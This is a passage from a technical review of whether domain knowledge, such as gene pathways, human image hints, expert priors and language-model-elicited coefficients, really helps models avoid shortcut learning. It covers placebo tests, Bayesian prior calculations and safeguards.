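The real pathways were not significantly better than random wiring for any of the 15 models. Random wiring was significantly better for the last three in the table, though by very little. A lucky shuffle is unlikely to explain this, because 30 different shuffles gave similar results for the five models that were quick enough to retrain that often. Removing the most predictive genes, which might have masked the value of the pathways, made no difference.

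Caranzano and colleagues conclude that these models benefit from having few connections, regardless of which ones. With thousands of genes and few patients, a network with fewer weights is less able to fit noise. They also tested whether the number of connections set by biological knowledge was the best one, by removing between 60% and 99% of connections at random. The biological level was never significantly better than the best alternative, and was significantly worse for two of the five models.

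Explanations from models with real pathways were not clearly more biologically relevant than those from models with random ones either. Of the 100 most important features in DeepKEGG, 21 were known to be related to tumours with real pathways and 20 with random ones. A list of plausible genes is therefore poor evidence that a network has used the biological knowledge built into its connections.

Caranzano and colleagues suggest several reasons the pathways do not help. The databases cover only some genes, so the wiring may exclude an important gene that nobody has annotated. The databases also describe pathways as fixed, whereas real ones change with the state of the cell and the course of a disease. A neuron named after a pathway may also combine several unrelated signals during training.

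The study is limited as evidence about shortcut learning because its training and test patients came from the same datasets, so it could not detect a benefit that appears only in another population. Results also varied a lot between splits (the standard deviation for PASNet was 0.067), so the tests may have missed a small benefit in some models. Finally, pathways only specify which genes belong together, so the result doesn't show that knowing the sign or size of an effect would be equally useless.

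Older comparisons are hard to interpret because many researchers compared a pathway network only with a fully connected one. For example, Verplaetse, Passemiers and colleagues (2023), in *Large sample size and nonlinear sparse models outline epistatic effects*, predicted inflammatory bowel disease from genetic variants. Their pathway network had an AUC of 0.758, compared with 0.743 for a fully connected one. But the pathway network had 25,503 parameters and the fully connected one had 6.5 million, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the biology and how much from the network's size.

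*Visible neural networks for multi-omics integration* (Selby, Jakhmola and colleagues, 2025), a review of 86 papers on such networks, cites a study by Pedersen and colleagues that conflicts with Caranzano and colleagues' result. In that study, P-NET clearly did worse with random connections, whereas in the table above it loses at most 0.012. The two groups may have randomised or tuned the network differently, but the disagreement is unresolved.

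### Knowledge that beats its placebo

In some other studies, the content clearly mattered. *DeepGAMI* uses gene regulatory networks to predict schizophrenia and a measure of Alzheimer's disease. It compared the real networks with random ones and with mixed ones, which included each real link with 80% probability and any other link with 20% probability. On every task, the real networks did best, the mixed ones came second and the random ones came last. Because performance improved with the accuracy of the prior, this result is more convincing than a single comparison.

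*Gene Ontology-Guided Hierarchical Spatial Gene Expression Prediction from Histopathology Images* (2026) predicts gene activity from microscope images of tissue, using a hierarchy that groups genes by function. Replacing the hierarchy with a random one lowered the correlation between predicted and measured activity by an average of 0.027 across nine datasets.

*VANDAM* (Levy, Larey and colleagues, 2026) studied networks that learn from DNA sequences by predicting hidden letters or the next letter. It added a penalty for failing to predict six physical properties of each stretch of DNA, such as its curvature and how easily its strands separate. Across four networks and nine later tasks, the penalty improved 29 of 36 results compared with the same amount of ordinary training. Controls with matched but non-biological targets indicated that the gains depended on the content of the targets, not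 just on having an extra task.

The quality of the knowledge may partly explain the difference. A biophysical model can calculate the curvature of any DNA sequence, while a pathway database leaves out many genes and doesn't account for the state of the cell. A dispute about image recognition shows that how the training uses the knowledge also matters.

### Human hints and random hints

In visual question answering, a model answers a question about an image. These models often exploit a shortcut in the question's wording. If most yes-or-no questions in the training data have the answer "no", a model can do well by answering "no" without using the image. The dataset VQA-CPv2 exposes this shortcut by changing how common each answer is between training and test.

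Two methods, HINT and SCR, try to remove the shortcut with human hints about which parts of an image matter. HINT penalises a model when its gradients rank image regions differently from the way people rank them. SCR penalises it when an unimportant region has more influence on the correct answer than an important one. Both raised test accuracy by 8 to 10 points.

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated the training with bad hints. In one version they inverted the human scores, so that the penalty pushed the model towards irrelevant regions. In another they gave each region a random score, either fixed throughout training or redrawn on each pass through the data. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

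| Hints | HINT, training | HINT, test | SCR, training | SCR, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hints or penalty | 84.0 | 40.1 | 84.0 | 40.1 |
| Human | 73.9 | 48.2 | 75.9 | 49.1 |
| Irrelevant regions | 71.2 | 48.0 | 75.7 | 49.2 |
| Random, fixed | 72.0 | 48.1 | 70.0 | 49.1 |
| Random, changing | 71.9 | 48.1 | 69.6 | 49.2 |

All the hints helped equally. Models with different hints also tended to get the same questions right and wrong, agreeing on about 90% or more of them. Shrestha and colleagues think that the penalties work by disrupting what the model has learned about the frequency of answers. Training accuracy fell in every case, and nearly all the improvement came from yes-or-no questions, where the more common answer changed from "no" in training to "yes" in the test. With human hints, HINT raised accuracy on these questions from 41.1% to 65.2%, but accuracy on questions that were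 neither yes-or-no nor about numbers rose only from 47.2% to 47.5%.

They tested this idea with a penalty that needs no hints. It adds a second prediction loss with a target score of zero for every possible answer, so any confident answer, right or wrong, increases the loss. Applying this penalty to just 1% of the training examples gave a test accuracy of 48.9%, about the same as HINT and SCR. On a dataset whose answers were equally common in training and test, all these methods reduced accuracy.

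The human hints had some effect on attributions, since models trained with them relied on relevant regions more often than models trained with bad hints. But the most influential region was among the three most relevant for only 30% of HINT's correct answers and 20% of SCR's.

### Which part of the loss uses the hints

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VISFIS*, replied with a method that fails the moment its hints are random, which is the desired result in a placebo test. Its loss adds four terms to the ordinary prediction loss:

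- **Sufficiency:** the model must give the right answer when it receives only the regions marked as important.
- **Uncertainty:** it must spread its probability evenly over all answers when it receives only the unimportant regions.
- **Alignment:** its attributions should resemble the human scores.
- **Invariance:** its attributions for unimportant regions should be zero.

The next table gives accuracy on test questions whose answers occur at different frequencies than in training. The marks in CLEVR-XAI are exact because a computer generated the scenes. The second row is a control that uses no hints. It hides random regions during training and still requires the right answer.

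| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.8% | 31.8% | 28.8% |
| Random regions hidden, no hints | 39.1% | 31.7% | 29.3% |
| VisFIS with real hints | 43.8% | 34.9% | 31.2% |
| VisFIS with random hints | 33.3% | 29.9% | 27.5% |

Real hints also slightly improved accuracy on questions like those in training. This is a good sign, because HINT and SCR improved test accuracy only while losing training accuracy. On CLEVR-XAI, hiding random regions produced about a third of the total gain, so the annotations account for at most the remaining two-thirds.

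Ying and colleagues then gave random hints to one term at a time and real hints to the other three. With random hints for sufficiency, accuracy on CLEVR-XAI fell from 43.8% to 36.7%, the level of ordinary training. Accuracy was 39.6% with random hints for alignment and 41.9% with random hints for uncertainty. With random hints for invariance it was 44.2%, so that term worked just as well with meaningless hints.

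The sufficiency term depends on content because the marked regions have to contain the answer. If the question is about the colour of a ball and the hint marks a table, the model has to answer without seeing the ball and can learn only from the wording of the question. With random hints, the model therefore learns the shortcut. The invariance term does not depend on content in this way, because the model can reduce its attributions for any set of regions and still use the others, or use the same regions in a way that the attribution does not measure. This is a reason for caution about the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues, which has the same purpose, although their masks covered a known decoy and the masks here covered ordinary parts of a scene.

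Some of the "real" hints in this literature were also wrong. Models for visual question answering usually receive a list of objects found by a detector, not the image. *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (Reich and Schultz, 2024) found that only 30% of its training questions from GQA came with all the objects needed to answer them. The standard procedure also marks an object as relevant if it is in the right place, whatever the detector identified it as. It marked 5.4 objects per question, while only 2.6 matched in both place and content.

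They repaired the training data by adding missing objects, correcting misidentified ones and marking only true matches. They then tested on questions with shifted answers and complete visual information. A simple alignment penalty raised accuracy from 62.5% to 66.2% with the repaired data, but lowered it from 55.9% to 55.3% with the usual data. People had earlier dismissed this penalty as ineffective, but its hints seem to have been too poor to be useful. A failed placebo test can therefore mean either that the loss does not depend on the knowledge, as with invariance, or that the knowledge was already bad before it was scrambled.

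### When a wrong prior still helps

Random hints made VisFIS worse than ordinary training but did not harm HINT. For a Gaussian prior on a coefficient, we can calculate exactly how much harm an error does. In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, a study of priors written by language models, Zou and Liu (2026) give the condition under which a wrong prior is still better than none.

Take n observations with noise variance σ², and assume the features are uncorrelated and standardised, so that we can treat each coefficient separately. The true coefficient is θ, the expert's target is μ, and the expert's error is δ = μ − θ. The prior has variance τ². In the weighted average of target and least-squares estimate described earlier, the target then has the weight

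w = σ² / (σ² + nτ²)

The target contributes a constant error of wδ. The least-squares estimate is correct on average and has variance σ²/n, so it contributes (1 − w)²σ²/n. The mean squared error is

w²δ² + (1 − w)²σ²/n

Without a prior it is σ²/n. The prior therefore helps as long as the first error is no larger than the second, which after moving one term across and dividing by w becomes

wδ² ≤ (2 − w)σ²/n

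Inserting the formula for w and simplifying gives

n(δ² − 2τ²) ≤ σ²

If δ² is at most 2τ², meaning the expert is wrong by no more than 1.4 times the prior's standard deviation, the left side is never positive and the prior helps at every sample size. If the error is larger, the prior helps up to n = σ²/(δ² − 2τ²) and does harm at larger sample sizes.

If the expert is wrong by 0.4, the prior variance is 0.04 (a standard deviation of 0.2) and the noise variance is 1, the crossover is at 1/(0.16 − 0.08) = 12.5 observations. The last column of the table shows the same mistake with a prior standard deviation of 0.3, which makes 2τ² = 0.18, just above δ² = 0.16.

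| Observations | No prior | Prior variance 0.04 | Prior variance 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.117 | 0.095 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.090 | 0.067 |
| 20 | 0.050 | 0.059 | 0.041 |
| 100 | 0.0100 | 0.0128 | 0.0097 |

A wrong prior helps most when data are scarce, because even a poor guess is better than a very noisy estimate. The table also shows that overconfidence does more harm than the mistake itself. The expert is equally wrong in both columns, but the prior is harmless when the expert is slightly less certain.

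However, using no prior is a weak baseline, since anyone can use ridge regression without consulting an expert. Zou and Liu show that if the two priors have the same variance, the expert's target does better than ridge's target of zero exactly when the expert's error, |δ|, is smaller than the size of the true coefficient, |θ|. For a true coefficient of 0.5, any target between 0 and 1 does better than ridge. In general, the target must have the right sign and be less than twice the true size, and a target with the wrong sign always does worse than ridge.

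These results assume that the data come from the target population, where people will use the model. Suppose instead that the data come from a source population where a shortcut makes the coefficient too high by 1. With 20 observations, least squares has a mean squared error of 1.05 in the target population. A prior from the expert who is wrong by 0.4 in the same direction, with a variance of 0.04, reduces this to 0.45. More data no longer make the prior harmful, because they move the estimate towards the wrong value. With 1,000 observations, the error is 1.00 without the prior and 0.97 with it. The prior helps only slightly here because the data far outweigh it.

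### Safeguards that use the data

In practice nobody knows δ, so analysts use the data to set how far to trust a prior. One way is to choose the prior width that maximises the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the observed labels averaged over the prior on the coefficients. This probability is low for a narrow prior around a bad target, and also for a very wide prior, which is spread over too many coefficient values.

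When the features are uncorrelated, this leads to a simple formula. Each least-squares estimate differs from its target partly through sampling noise, with variance σ²/n, and partly because the target is wrong. Subtracting the first from the average squared gap leaves the second:

τ² = average of (least-squares estimate − target)² − σ²/n

or zero if this is negative. With 20 observations and noise variance 1, sampling noise accounts for 0.05. An average squared gap of 0.06 gives τ² = 0.01, and the targets get 83% of the weight. A gap of 0.25 gives τ² = 0.20, and they get 20%. With correlated features, a computer alternates between fitting the coefficients and updating the width.

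For five or more uncorrelated coefficients, this method has a lower total expected error than least squares, whatever the true coefficients are. It has no such guarantee against ridge regression. It also uses a single width for all the targets, so one wrong target reduces the weight on the others. If four of five targets are exact and the fifth is wrong by 1, the expected gap is 0.05 + 1/5 = 0.25, and all five lose 80% of their weight.

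A mixture prior combines the expert's prior with a vague one instead of committing to one width. Each starts with, say, equal probability, which Bayes' theorem then updates according to how well each prior predicted the data. Suppose the expert's prior for one coefficient is centred at 0.8 with variance 0.04, and the vague prior is centred at zero with variance 1. If least squares on 20 observations gives 0.7, the expert's prior ends up with 80% probability. If it gives −0.5, the expert's prior falls to 0.03%, and the estimate is almost the same as without the expert. Zou and Liu found this gradual adjustment safer than a rule that either accepts or rejects the whole prior.

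Langseth and colleagues recommend cross-validating λ. This is the most general safeguard because it also works for attribution targets and deep networks, where the marginal likelihood is hard to calculate.

### What the source data cannot judge

All three safeguards measure a prior by how well it agrees with the source population, so they protect against an expert who is wrong about that population. In shortcut learning, however, the expert may be wrong about the source population but right about the target population.

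In the example with two correlated inputs, least squares at the source hospital gives weights of 0.17 for C and 0.67 for S, while the best weights for the second hospital are 0.7 and 0. If an expert gave those best weights as targets, they would be 0.85 away from the least-squares solution, but wrong targets of 0 and 0.8 would be only 0.21 away. With enough data, maximum marginal likelihood would therefore give the correct targets a wide prior and the wrong ones a narrow prior. A mixture would discard the correct targets and keep the wrong ones. Cross-validation would choose a λ near zero for the correct targets but could allow a large λ for the wrong ones, because they have almost the same source error as least squares. If S duplicated C exactly, as in the three-feature example, none of the safeguards could distinguish the correct targets from the wrong ones.

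The pneumonia data provide a real example of the mixture calculation. A doctor expects a positive coefficient for asthma, but the data give a negative one, and the safeguard favours the data. Zou and Liu acknowledge that their own checks have the same limit, since a prior with the same bias as the data will pass them.

Better safeguards need information from outside the source. With data from several hospitals, analysts can cross-validate by leaving out one whole hospital at a time, which helps when the shortcut differs between hospitals. Otherwise they can fix the prior's strength in advance, as Sullivan and Greenland did, and show how the predictions change over a range of strengths. The automatic methods are still useful for finding conflicts between the data and the expert's prior. If the data support a much wider prior than the expert gave, either the expert is mistaken or something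 in the source population is hiding the relation, and analysts have to find out which before choosing λ.

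## Can a language model stand in for the experts?

Getting a prior from experts is slow. As Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2025) note in *AutoElicit*, specialists need training in probability before they can state their beliefs as distributions, and many projects lack the resources for that training. A cardiologist might be able to specify distributions for ten features, but is unlikely to do so for the thousand or more in some hospital datasets.

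A large language model has been trained on much of the published literature and can respond within seconds. *LLM-Select* describes a simple way to use one in place of an expert. Researchers ask a model such as GPT-4 to score how important a feature like blood pressure is for predicting heart failure. Selecting features by these scores worked about as well as the lasso, even though the language model never saw the training data.

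### Asking for coefficients

Capstick and colleagues ask for the same numbers that a human expert would give:

1. A researcher describes the task and the features in a two-part prompt, and a language model rewrites each part ten times. Combining the versions gives 100 descriptions.
2. For each description, the language model returns a mean and a standard deviation for every coefficient.
3. The prior for each coefficient is a weighted mixture of its 100 Gaussian distributions. If half the answers centre on 0.2 and half on 0.8, the prior can have two peaks.
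4. Bayes' theorem combines this prior with the labelled data, as it would with an expert's prior.

Their most informative test used private data, which no language model could have memorised. Sensors recorded the daily activity and physiology of 78 people living with dementia, and urine tests on 371 of the recorded days showed whether the person had a urinary infection. Priors from all three language models tested improved accuracy at every training size. With an elicited prior, the predictive model needed only about 15 labels to match the best accuracy reached without one, which saved 220 days of collecting labels.

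The baseline was a fixed Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1. Ridge regression with a tuned penalty would have been a stronger baseline, so the benefit may be smaller than it looks. On a heart-disease dataset, GPT-3.5-turbo mostly returned the same prior as the baseline, so it made no difference, while two stronger models gave more useful answers.

### Asking for penalty weights

Zhang, Sagan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Lasso*, ask for less. The language model gives each feature j a score vⱼ between 0.1 (very important) and 1 (unimportant), and the lasso penalty becomes

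λ Σ vⱼ^η |θⱼ|

The exponent η, chosen by cross-validation, sets how strongly the scores affect the penalty. At η = 0, the method is the ordinary lasso. At η = 1, the penalty on a given coefficient is ten times as large for a gene scored 1 as for a gene scored 0.1, and at η = 2 it is a hundred times as large. In one version, the language model also receives relevant passages from a database of human genes and diseases.

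The tasks were to distinguish types of lymphoma and lung cancer using the activity of 1,000 or more genes. The version of LLM-Lasso with the database made fewer errors than the ordinary lasso and used fewer genes. In another test, Zhang and colleagues replaced the names of the 800 most relevant genes with random strings. GPT-4o still scored the strings, often with invented justifications. Selecting features directly by these scores did worse than selecting them at random, but LLM-Lasso's performance stayed close to the ordinary lasso's because cross-validation could reduce η.

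LLM-Lasso can do worse than the lasso on new data, although its paper states that it never can. The claim holds for the cross-validation error, since η = 0, which gives the ordinary lasso, is always an option. Skinner, Guo and Li (2026), in *LLM Sparsity Prior for Robust Feature Selection*, simulated 1,000 features, of which 20 mattered, with 100 or 250 observations. When the scores were mediocre, the error in LLM-Lasso's coefficients reached 1.64 times that of the lasso. In one such setting, LLM-Lasso selected irrelevant features with the top score 35.6% of the time and never selected relevant features with the lowest score. With so few observations, cross-validation is noisy enough to choose a large η by mistake.

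Skinner and colleagues use the scores more cautiously, to set the prior probability that each feature belongs in the model. They also put half of the prior probability on ignoring the scores. Random scores then did almost no harm in the simulations.

They tested this on unpublished records of heart-surgery patients, predicting a blood marker of kidney injury from over 1,000 features in groups of 163 to 265 patients. When the language model scored features from 1 to 5, the squared error fell by an average of 5% in the standard version of their model. When they asked the language model for inclusion probabilities directly, the error rose in all five groups. Like human experts, language models seem to be better at ranking features than at assigning numbers to them.

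The group behind LLM-Lasso has since proposed a stronger safeguard. In *Learning When to Trust LLM Priors*, Zhang, Sagan and colleagues (2026) train several kinds of model with and without the scores and weight each by how well it predicts held-out examples. They prove that the combination predicts about as well as the best weighted average of these models, including those that ignore the scores. The guarantee covers only new data from the source population.

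### Judging another model's explanations

Koebler and colleagues apply a language model to images, where there are no named coefficients to ask about. Experts write a short description of each class, and a *vision-language model*, which accepts both images and text, applies it to individual images. Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*, proceed as follows:

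1. They select the training images on which the classifier is most confident, because shortcuts are often easy to learn. On knee X-rays with a hospital tag as the shortcut, 56% of the selected images contained a tag, compared with 25% of randomly chosen ones.
2. They compute the classifier's attributions and group the pixels that raised the score of the correct class into a few regions.
3. A vision-language model called the critic receives the image, the regions, the correct label and the experts' description, and writes an assessment of whether each region is relevant.
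4. A second model, the judge, turns each assessment into a yes or no.
5. The irrelevant regions become a mask, and the classifier trains further with the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues.

On digits with grey squares in the corners, the resulting masks worked almost as well as exact ones. In the knee training set, 50% of the healthy knees had a tag, compared with only 2.5% of the arthritic ones. The method raised worst-group accuracy without lowering average accuracy, both on the knees and on skin photographs with coloured patches. On the knees, discarding images to balance the groups raised worst-group accuracy more but lowered average accuracy considerably.

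The next table compares three models in the roles of critic and judge on the knee data.

| Critic and judge | Rejected regions that contained part of a tag | Gain in worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 42% | 9 points |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 16 points |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 20 points |

Better judgements gave larger gains, which suggests that the content of the masks matters. But GPT-4o-mini produced nearly half of the best gain even though most of the regions it rejected contained no tag. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the extra training and the penalty, regardless of which regions are masked. Training with random masks could measure how much.

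The kind of knowledge the critic contributed also matters. In the knee images, it could not identify which part of the joint was relevant, so it rejected only the tags, and recognising that a printed letter is not part of a knee takes no medical expertise. In the skin photographs, it rejected everything outside the lesion, which can also remove shortcuts that nobody has noticed, such as shadows.

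### Predictions for a new population

Langseth and colleagues tested whether priors from language models help when the population changes. They used six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each with and without a reasoning mode, and asked each of the twelve variants for 50 complete sets of coefficients. They built the prior from the 50 sets as they would from the answers of 50 experts.

The table shows the gain over ridge regression or its logistic equivalent for one split of the source data. Gains are reductions in squared error for house prices and cancer deaths, and increases in AUC for heart disease and diabetes.

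| Dataset | Source → new population | Training examples | Gain at home | Gain in new population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | Newer → older housing | 284 | 13.2% | 11.2% |
| Cancer deaths by US county | South → other regions | 1,106 | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| Heart disease | Cleveland → Hungary and Switzerland | 242 | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Diabetes | Up to age 29 → over 29 | 316 | 3.7% | 1.0% |
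| Income | Private sector → other sectors | 27,124 | None | None |

The priors helped on four of the five datasets. The largest reduction in squared error, averaged over repeated splits of the source data, was 7.9%, for house prices. On heart disease, the predicted probabilities improved much more than the ranking of patients. Their log loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions heavily, fell by about 12%.

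A prior can improve predictions in a new population by reducing the noise in the coefficients, which helps in the source population too, or by moving the coefficients away from relations that hold only in the source. The second correction should help in the new population but make little difference in the source, or even worsen predictions there, as the correct target for S did in the example with two correlated inputs.

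On house prices, heart disease and diabetes, the prior helped at least as much in the training population as in the new one. These datasets have only about 240 to 320 training examples, so the fitted coefficients are noisy, and pulling them towards sensible values helps in both populations. The prior regularised better than ridge on these datasets, but the results are not evidence that it corrected a shift. Only the result on cancer deaths looks like a correction. With 1,106 counties, the coefficients were already stable in the training population, and the prior helped only outside the South. But nobody identified which relation had failed to transfer, and the result comes from one pair of populations.

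Langseth and colleagues ran unusually thorough placebo tests. They either moved the prior's numbers to the wrong features or flipped their signs at random, and chose the penalty strength again for every scrambled prior. Across four datasets, three forms of prior and both kinds of scrambling, the real prior was significantly better in 20 of 24 comparisons. The prior's content clearly mattered, but some of it came from the researchers. In their prompts, they gave the language models hints about the expected signs of the main features and, for diabetes, told them that glucose was the strongest predictor.

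The choice of language model and form of prior made a large difference. Across 48 combinations, squared error on house prices ranged from 2.3% higher than ridge's to 11.2% lower. Choosing the combination by cross-validation reduced the error by only 2.7%. On every dataset, the worst combination did worse than using no prior knowledge, so a study that tried only one language model could have found that the prior helped or that it hurt.

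On the income data, cross-validation reduced the prior's influence almost to nothing. The prior may have contained nothing useful, or it may have contained a correction for the new population that could not improve the cross-validation score on source data. The experiment cannot show which explanation is correct.

### An audit on small samples

Zou and Liu used a stricter baseline. On each benchmark, they compared the language model's prior with the best of several priors centred at zero, most of which adapt their strength to the data. They trained on 20 examples at a time and averaged the root mean squared error over 100 random splits.

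The clearest gain, 5.8%, was on 1,434 house sales recorded in New York between 20 May and 30 June 2026, after the language model's training data ended. The gain shrank to 2.2% with 50 examples and disappeared by 100. The gains on two other benchmarks were marginal, at 3.2% for California house prices with a simulated outcome and 0.8% for the progression of diabetes. On real California house prices, the language model's prior had an error about 25% higher than the best alternative. A few extreme houses caused that result, and without them the language model's prior was the best.

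They then wrote a rule for choosing further datasets before looking at any, which gave 18 more problems. The prior lowered the error on six of these, by 1.7% to 7.4%, raised it on four, by 8.8% to 57%, and made little difference on the other eight. Two of the four failures were synthetic datasets whose descriptions did not match how the data had been generated, so the language model had the wrong information. All 18 results come from one small, fast model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and a stronger one might do better.

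Zou and Liu tested where the useful information came from by replacing the feature names with labels such as "feature_1" and removing the task description. Claude Opus 4.7 then returned a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 for every coefficient, and Gemini's means were zero or close to it. When the researchers forbade zeros, the signs were right 52% of the time, no better than guessing, so the benefit depends on meaningful names.

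This control cannot show whether a language model is recalling a familiar dataset or applying general knowledge. The model could not have recalled the New York sales data, but it could have recalled how house prices usually behave. A further test used three problems from physics and economics, such as the loss of pressure along a pipe, with prompts that described each setting without giving the formula. Gemini got the sign of every relevant coefficient right and gave every irrelevant variable a mean of exactly zero, but it often got the sizes of the relevant coefficients wrong.

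### Why twenty answers are no better than one

Averaging the answers of twenty independent experts usually improves on asking one, because their mistakes partly cancel. Zou and Liu found that language models' mistakes hardly cancel, because their errors had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, across the two companies' models and across paraphrases of the question.

If each answer's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the average of K answers has an error variance of

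σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K)

Suppose a single answer is typically wrong by 0.4. If the errors were independent, the average of 20 answers would be wrong by about 0.09. If the errors had a correlation of 0.95, the average would be wrong by 0.39, and adding more answers would not reduce it further. In the audit, averaging 20 real answers left the prior's centre as far from the truth as a single answer did.

Treating the answers as independent causes the damage. A common way to combine Gaussian beliefs is to add their precisions (1 divided by each variance), so 20 equally confident answers produce a standard deviation of 0.09. The prior's distance from the truth is then more than four times its standard deviation, and it is harder to correct with data.

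The mixture in AutoElicit avoids this problem because it keeps the uncertainty stated in each answer instead of narrowing it. Rephrasing the question still does not make the centre more accurate, as the audit found with 60 answers to 20 paraphrases.

Langseth and colleagues measure certainty by how much the answers differ. This has a related weakness, because a mistake that all the answers share does not show up as disagreement. For the house prices, one model gave exactly the same number in all 50 answers for four of the eleven features, which fixed those coefficients almost regardless of the data. This happened to work well on that dataset, where the prior gave no average gain without the certainties. On cancer deaths, however, using the certainties reduced the average gain from 2.4% to about 1%.

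Much of the shared error arises because language models tend to give each feature's marginal effect when features are correlated, while the regression needs its partial effect. On the California data, this mismatch accounted for 97% of the squared distance between the prior's centre and the true coefficients. Neither asking explicitly for partial effects nor converting the answers using the correlations in the full dataset solved the problem.

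### Limiting the harm

The language models' stated uncertainty was unreliable. Their 95% intervals contained between 10% and 100% of the true coefficients, depending on the problem. Zou and Liu therefore tested three ways of using the data to determine how far to trust a prior.

Choosing the prior's width by marginal likelihood reduced the harm from bad priors about fourfold. On one air-quality dataset, the increase in error fell from 17.5% to 4.3%. It also raised error slightly, by 0.5% to 2.5%, on three benchmarks where the original prior was good.

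A rule that either accepted or rejected the whole prior was less reliable. It accepted the prior if a rough estimate of the coefficients was at least as close to the prior's centre as to zero. On the air-quality data, two features almost determine the outcome, so the estimated coefficients were large, the test was easy to pass, and the rule accepted the harmful prior in every split. In its worst case across the further problems, it did 13.9% worse than the better choice would have.

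The mixture of the language model's prior and a vague one was the safest of the three, with a worst case of 7.5%.

### What this says about shortcuts

Most of these experiments were not designed to test shortcuts. Capstick et al., Zhang et al., Skinner et al., and Zou and Liu drew their training and test examples from the same population, so their gains show that a prior can reduce noise in small samples. Langseth et al. changed the population but did not know which relations, if any, were shortcuts.

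The evidence on known shortcuts comes from Koebler and colleagues and from Yang and colleagues, who built concept bottlenecks from questions that GPT-4 wrote based on medical texts. Both groups used language models mainly to identify what is relevant to a diagnosis, and the training data determined how much weight it received. This is a more limited task than supplying coefficients, and language models seem to do it better.

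It is hard to predict how a language model's coefficients would affect a shortcut such as scanner type. In the physics problems, the language model gave irrelevant variables coefficients of zero, which is encouraging because the three-feature example needs a zero target for the scanner. But those variables had no misleading association with the outcome, and a language model that outputs marginal effects might give the scanner a positive coefficient. If the scanner appears in the records only as an unexplained code, the model would probably return the standard zero-centred prior, which amounts to ridge regression.

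A direct test would be straightforward. Researchers could ask a language model for coefficients for a set of features that includes a known shortcut, without identifying the shortcut or suggesting the sign of any coefficient. They could then fix the prior's strength in advance, train on data where the shortcut correlates with the disease, and test on data where it does not. Ridge regression and a shuffled prior would serve as controls.

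## Do expert priors reproduce a field's biases?

A language model's prior repeats what researchers have published, and a specialist's prior depends largely on the same literature. If a field has neglected some features or measured others badly, a penalty based on the field's knowledge can reproduce those faults in a model.

Expert priors are most dangerous when the data fit several explanations equally well, as when two features always vary together. The prior then determines how the model divides the weight between them, and a mistaken prior does not reduce accuracy in the source population. The mistake appears only in another population where the features do not vary together, or when somebody acts on the model's explanation.

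### A famous gene and an unstudied one

Suppose that in each patient in a study, gene A is exactly as active as gene B, but only B affects the disease. A is well studied and on the experts' list of known features, while hardly anyone has studied B. Because B duplicates a listed gene, the EYE penalty puts all the weight on A, as it would if A were the cause. The model predicts as accurately in this study as it would using B, but a drug that blocks A would not help the patients.

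Suppose the outcome equals the activity of the causal gene, and both genes have mean 0 and variance 1. In a new population where the genes are uncorrelated, a model that uses only the wrong gene has a mean squared error of 2, while always predicting the average outcome gives an error of 1. A weak ridge penalty splits the weight equally between the two genes and gives an error of 0.5. The list is still worth using if it is right often enough. The table shows the expected error in the new population when the list names the causal gene with probability p.

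| p | All weight on the listed gene (EYE) | Equal weights (ridge) | Weight p on the listed gene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.18 |

EYE does better than an equal split only if p is above 0.75. The best weight for the listed gene is p, so if the list is right nine times in ten, the listed gene should get nine-tenths of the weight. A weak Gaussian prior centred at zero, with nine times as much variance for A as for B, would produce that split.

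Real genes are seldom perfectly correlated, which gives the causal gene some advantage. Suppose B is the cause, the correlation is ρ, data are unlimited, and the loss is half the mean squared error plus λ times the EYE penalty. Setting the derivatives to zero shows that the famous gene still gets the larger weight whenever λ > 1 − ρ.

| Correlation of A and B | λ | Weight on A (listed) | Weight on B (the cause) |
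|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.12 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 |

In the second row, the error is only about 0.03 in the source population but 1.37 where the genes are uncorrelated. Ridge regression would always give B the larger weight here. Choosing λ by the rule for concept credible models makes the problem worse, because it strengthens the list's influence until accuracy noticeably drops. In real records, that influence may grow a lot before this happens, since even a randomly permuted list barely lowered the AUC in the hospital-infection study.

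### Research follows earlier research

How often a list is right depends on how a field chooses what to study. *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* (Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues, 2018) combined 36 sources of data on human protein-coding genes. The 16% of these genes that researchers had reported on by 1991 accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015.

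Much of this pattern follows from how easy a gene was to study with older methods. A model using 430 physical, chemical and biological properties of each gene, such as its length and how much RNA different tissues make from it, predicted the number of publications on the gene with a rank correlation of 0.64. Adding the number of publications on related genes in other organisms raised this to 0.87. A similar model predicted funding from the US National Institutes of Health with a rank correlation of 0.70, and adding 3,176 features describing the genes' known links to disease raised it only to 0.73.

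Fame is still some evidence that a gene matters. Stoeger and colleagues found that the most studied genes were three to five times as likely as the least studied to be sensitive to damaging mutations, or to turn up in genome-wide searches for genes linked to human traits. But they received 13 times as much attention. If we treat three to five as the odds that the more famous gene of a pair is the one that matters, p lies between 0.75 and 0.83, and EYE would do no better, or only slightly better, than an equal split. Using the amount of attention as the measure of confidence would give odds of 13 to 1, or p = 0.93. This calculation is rough, because general signs of importance are weak evidence of a gene's role in a particular disease.

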